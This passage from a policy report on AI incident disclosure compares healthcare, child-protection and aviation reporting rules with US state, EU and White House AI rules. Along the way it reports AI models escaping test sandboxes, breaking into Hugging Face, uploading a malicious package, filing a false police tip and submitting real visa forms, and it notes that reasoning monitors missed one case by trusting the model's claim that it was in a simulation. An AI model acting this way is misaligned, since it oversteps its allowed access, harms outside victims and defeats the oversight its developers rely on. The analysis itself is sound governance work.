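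The searches may have missed some incidents. Anthropic tested monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package, because they relied on the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. The wider search did find that incident, but the same weakness could cause others to be missed. Anthropic also reported only that it had found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less severe ones. The false police tip came to light a few weeks later, although it had been made in July, before either search began.

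Other developers' totals are even harder to interpret. Google and Meta heard about their cases from Irregular, which could tell them only about its own tests, so neither company's account is evidence about what its models have done elsewhere. There is also little reason to think the problem is confined to four American companies. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, among those whose models went out of bounds in hacking tests that summer.

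Near misses are probably the largest group of hidden incidents. In its 31 August post, Anthropic mentioned that its models had made use of "various sandboxing misconfigurations", meaning flaws in the isolation of its internal tests, without compromising anything outside. Anthropic didn't say how many there were, and there are no outside victims who could report them.

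## Which disclosure rules have worked, and do AI rules resemble them?

In 2026 AI developers mostly decided for themselves when to tell victims and the public about an incident. Hospitals, schools and airlines once had similar freedom, and governments have restricted it with several kinds of rules. Some of those rules are decades old, so there is evidence about how well they work.

### Telling the patient

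A duty of candour is a legal or professional duty to tell affected people, and sometimes authorities, when something has gone wrong. Robert Francis recommended a statutory duty in his second report on Stafford Hospital, and NHS trusts in England have had one since November 2014. If an unexpected incident appears to have caused death or at least moderate harm, the trust must tell the patient or family as soon as reasonably practicable. It must also apologise, explain what it knows and follow up in writing.

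The duty was already in force when managers at the Countess of Chester Hospital kept the consultants' suspicions from parents. One weakness is that it depends on "the reasonable opinion of a healthcare professional" about whether an incident caused harm. If doctors attribute a death to prematurity, the duty may never apply. But that can't fully explain why managers at Chester didn't tell parents, because the consultants did think something was wrong.

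The penalties are also small. The maximum fine for failing to tell a patient is £2,500. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court ordered a Plymouth trust to pay about £12,500, most of it legal costs. Sums that small will hardly persuade a hospital to disclose if it fears a large negligence claim. When the Department of Health and Social Care asked for evidence on the duty in 2024, many respondents complained that trusts applied it inconsistently or treated it as paperwork. People with bad experiences are more likely to answer such a request, but there is little good evidence that trusts apply the duty well.

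### Reporting suspected child abuse

Mandatory reporting laws require people such as teachers, doctors and police officers to tell the authorities when they suspect child abuse. The duty falls on individuals, who don't need proof or their manager's permission to report. If such a law covered abbots, an abbot who moved a suspected monk to another parish without reporting him would be breaking it.

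In 2009, Western Australia began requiring certain professions to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues (2016) compared official records from before and after the change. Reports from those professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and confirmed cases roughly doubled, from 160 to 327. But the share of reports confirmed fell from 24% to 13%, and unconfirmed reports rose by about 1,600 a year. Some of these will have led to investigations of innocent families.

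This is a before-and-after comparison in one state, so publicity about abuse may account for part of the increase. It is still better evidence than anything available for the duty of candour.

Mandatory reporting can also fail. Indiana, where USA Gymnastics had its headquarters, required anyone with reason to believe that a child was a victim of abuse to report it immediately. The federation took 40 days to contact the FBI about Larry Nassar, and its chief executive later maintained that nobody had described abuse. IICSA's 2022 proposal for mandatory reporting in England and Wales would make it a crime for someone not to report abuse that they had witnessed or that a child had disclosed to them. Those triggers leave much less room for argument than Indiana's "reason to believe".

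### Near misses and crashes in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the other airline.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for it, but NASA receives the reports because pilots had been reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.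 This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so people will evidently report their own mistakes to an organisation that can't punish them. It is hard to know how many crashes the reports have prevented, because flying became much safer over the same period for many other reasons, including better engines and cockpit warnings. NASA cautions that the number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

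When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It is independent of the FAA and can demand evidence, but it can't punish anyone, and nobody can use its finding of probable cause in a lawsuit for damages. By its own count, recipients have acted on roughly four in five of its recommendations, which measures its influence but not how many lives it has saved.

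The board depends on airlines and manufacturers for technical help. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned around 2000 that this dependence let companies facing lawsuits influence its investigations. A similar problem arises when an AI developer chooses which week of its records an outside reviewer may examine, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

England set up a similar body for hospitals in 2017. Since October 2023 its investigators have been able to compel evidence, and the law restricts disclosure of what witnesses tell them. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that Thirlwall later criticised over the Countess of Chester. Investigators who work for a regulator may find it awkward to examine its failures.

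### The Hillsborough Law

The Hillsborough Law, formally the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, would extend a duty of candour to British public officials generally. It is named after the Sheffield football stadium where a crush killed 97 Liverpool fans in 1989. Police covered up their mistakes and blamed the fans.

*Duty of candour* (Markson, 2026) explains that the bill would require officials to act with "candour, transparency and frankness" and could make misleading the public a crime. The law reform charity JUSTICE welcomes these measures on its campaign page, *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, but objects that prosecutors would have to prove actual harm to convict anyone of misleading the public. JUSTICE has a point, because a successful cover-up can make the harm harder to prove.

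MPs approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a long dispute over whether it would apply to spies ended with the government agreeing that it would, with a secure process for sensitive information. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks. It was still in the Lords when UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page was updated on 26 November, and JUSTICE has a briefing dated December for the Lords' report stage, when peers debate amendments. The bill is therefore not yet law, and it would do little to make a private AI developer more candid because it is aimed at public bodies.

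### Three American state laws

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires American developers to report an AI that has escaped its test environment. Criminal hacking law doesn't help much, because it requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access. Most of the binding American rules come from three states.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the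 police, within 24 hours.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, now the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though many of the Illinois duties do not begin until 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

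New York and Illinois shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours and start the clock earlier. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts it when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York uses the same test, or the developer's own determination if that comes first. Under California's law, a developer could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until its lawyers finished their review, but that argument would be much weaker under the other two laws.

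All three laws sensibly let developers amend their first report, so they can report an incident before they fully understand it. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI apologised to Australia for waiting to complete its internal investigation of the Medicare break-in instead of sharing preliminary findings.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, a publisher for insurance professionals. The fines punish hiding an incident rather than having one, so they are the right kind of penalty for encouraging disclosure. But $3 million is very little for a company worth nearly $1 trillion.

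Under all three reporting duties, the developer reports to the state and doesn't have to tell the victim. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the developer and the state could both know about an incident before the victim does.

### The Hugging Face break-in under California's definition

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. The table applies this definition to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, assuming OpenAI's models exceeded the computing threshold.

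| What counts as a critical safety incident | What is known about Hugging Face | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), causing death or bodily injury | No known injury | No |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An attack by AI agents, but no sign of harm on the required scale | No |
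| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | The models escaped from a hacking test | Arguable |

The definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Apart from scale, the models' conduct fits quite well, because the definition covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

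The deception provision comes closest. It exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, but that exemption might not help OpenAI, which was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. However, a model that finds a hole in its test environment hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

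Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition. This is partly because lawmakers chose to narrow some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm, as a California State Assembly analysis records. A narrow definition keeps a small office from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, a reasonable concern after Western Australia's experience. But it also means that regulators hear about some dangers only after someone has died.

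California's law on frontier models may produce no reports for years, but its rule on driverless cars covers even minor collisions and so produces figures that researchers can use. Companies testing these cars on public roads must report collisions to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used those reports and the miles driven as a benchmark for a database built from media coverage. The media-based data had an average reporting delay of 170 days and were not enough to recover the true pattern of risk.

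### What Europe requires, and what the Commission has done

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report a "serious incident" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

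This definition is broader than the American state one, but it may not cover the Hugging Face incident, because stolen credentials and a disrupted company don't obviously amount to serious property damage. Anthropic's case in which a model deleted a company's records might be closer to that threshold.

A voluntary code of practice is more specific than the Act. Developers that sign it agree to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. The Commission has also published guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding.

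The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, explain that this duty formally applies from 2 August 2026, but amendments have postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They also warn that the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because the logs could be gone before anyone recognises a slowly developing compromise. Anthropic took six to eight months to find its January incident at Irregular. It still had the transcripts, but a developer that kept its logs for only six months might have lost them by then.

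Accounts conflict on what the Commission has done about the 2026 incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had "opened an investigation". But on 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

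The "investigation" most likely consisted of requests for information. If so, the Commission was planning formal proceedings but had not opened any by 4 December. Opening them would give it leverage, because the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts the developers' tests outside the Act. If they are right, a company could avoid a reporting duty because its model escaped before release, even though the escape affected a real victim's servers.

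### A demand and a guide from Washington

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department form. The model was supposed to use a practice copy of the form, but the copy had failed to load. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and that the model never compromised the department's systems.

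The same day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It told Anthropic to be open with the affected organisations and the public, and added that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." But the statement included no penalty and didn't define "incident" or "immediately". A company that wanted to comply could not tell whether it had to report every blocked attempt by a model to leave a test environment.

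Later that month the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance's central term, a "super intelligence control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the controls its operator had set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause, since the attacker was then using the model to commit a crime. A control near miss stops short of such an incident but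 creates a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

Under these definitions, the Hugging Face case is almost certainly a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one too. The guidance also recommends keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstructing what the agent did, and strengthening controls before restarting the system. It fits the 2026 incidents best, but companies don't have to follow it.

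### How the two sets of rules compare

| Rule | Who tells whom | Trigger | When the clock starts | Who can check | Protection for candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS duty of candour | Hospital tells patient or family | Unexpected incident with moderate harm or worse | When the hospital becomes aware | Care Quality Commission | An apology isn't in itself an admission of negligence |
| Child abuse reporting | Individual tells the authorities | Reasonable suspicion | On suspicion | Police or child protection agency | Usually immunity for reports in good faith |
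| Aviation reporting | Individual tells NASA | Any safety concern | At the event (ten days to gain protection) | NASA can question the reporter | Names removed, penalties usually waived |
| Crash investigation | Airline tells the safety board | Accident or listed serious incident | At the event | The board, with power to demand evidence | Probable cause can't be used in damages claims |
| California | Developer tells the state | Critical safety incident | On discovery (15 days) | State officials review the report | Report exempt from public-records law |
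| New York and Illinois | Developer tells the state | Essentially the same | On reasonable belief (72 hours) | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Report exempt from public-records law |
| EU AI Act | Developer tells the AI Office | Serious incident | No fixed deadline in the Act | Commission can demand documents and test models | Some confidentiality |
| White House demand | Developer tells those affected, the government and the public | "Incidents", undefined | "Immediately" | Unclear | None stated |
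| US agencies' guidance | Developer tells NIST, the NSA and CISA | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Nobody has to | Unclear |

The American state AI laws have short deadlines but very narrow triggers. Mandatory reporting of child abuse has a broader trigger, since a suspicion is enough and investigators then find out whether it is justified. This produces more false alarms, but teachers don't have to decide whether the abuse is severe enough before they report it.

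Outside checks on AI developers are weaker too. Crash investigators can take a flight recorder from the wreckage, whereas a state official normally sees only what a developer chose to write. Illinois will improve on this from 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor each year, whose pay can't depend on the result, and let the auditor read unredacted documents. The audit will cover the developer's safety framework, including its procedures for identifying incidents, but not whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

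A deadline that starts on discovery also does nothing about slow discovery, which accounted for most of the delay in the 2026 incidents. A 72-hour limit could have shortened the delay in reporting the incident with Australia's Medicare portal, if the law had applied, but it wouldn't have helped Anthropic find the false police tip in July. A developer that rarely reads its logs would discover fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet.

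### Should candour earn protection?

Aviation's reporting system has a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects people from a penalty if they meet certain conditions. The reporting provisions of the three state laws don't have one. These laws keep an incident report from journalists, but officials can still use it against the company that wrote it.

Hoefer explains why this might discourage candour. A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information, so a careful lawyer may leave much of it out. According to Hoefer, the AI governance think tank GovAI has recommended extending incident reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. Protection from penalties is one way to encourage such reports.

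The case is strongest for near misses, because they leave no victim to compensate, outsiders usually can't detect them, and other developers can learn from them. If one company finds that its models keep escaping through the same misconfiguration, its competitors may have the same problem, much as two airlines had the same misleading approach to Washington in 1974.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can protect wrongdoing. A company whose managers had ignored an alarm for weeks might file a report mainly to stop anyone from using the facts against it. Victims could lose evidence they need, and the company might take less care if it expects leniency. Secrecy would make this worse, because the public couldn't see how often the same company sought protection.

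Suppose developers have 50 near misses a year and report 10. Suppose a safe harbour then raises the share they report from 20% to 60% but also makes them slightly less careful, so they have 60 near misses and report 36. The extra 26 reports are worth having only if the lessons from them prevent more than 10 near misses a year, or prevent worse ones. Nobody has the data to estimate these numbers for AI. Aviation's experience suggests that a safe harbour can increase reporting, but we can't use it to judge whether AI developers would become less careful, because pilots are on the plane and so have an unusually strong reason to be careful.

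The aviation rules partly address the objection by excluding crimes and deliberate violations and by limiting repeated use. An AI version could also require developers to tell any victims before qualifying for protection, and could protect only the report itself, so victims could still obtain the underlying logs in court. With these limits, a safe harbour for near misses seems worth trying, but broad immunity for incidents that hurt people does not.

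Anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can keep pilots anonymous by removing their names because there are hundreds of thousands of them. From 2027, California must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents without identifying the companies, but only a handful of companies train models of this size. If the summary described a break-in at an AI hosting website, readers would know which company was involved.

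Aviation rules also protect the individual who reports, whereas the state laws put the duty to report on the company. An engineer who sees a near miss may have different interests from her employer. SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, but Illinois defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition could exclude a programmer who notices something odd in a log. Letting her report it confidentially to a body outside the company would be closer to the NASA system than any rule now in force.

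Outside testers need a different kind of protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators because their work can reveal more than developers publish. One such evaluator, Irregular, knew about Google's incidents weeks before the public did. A legal right to report incidents to a regulator despite a confidentiality agreement could protect testers from losing contracts or being sued. Developers would also know that someone else might report an incident first.
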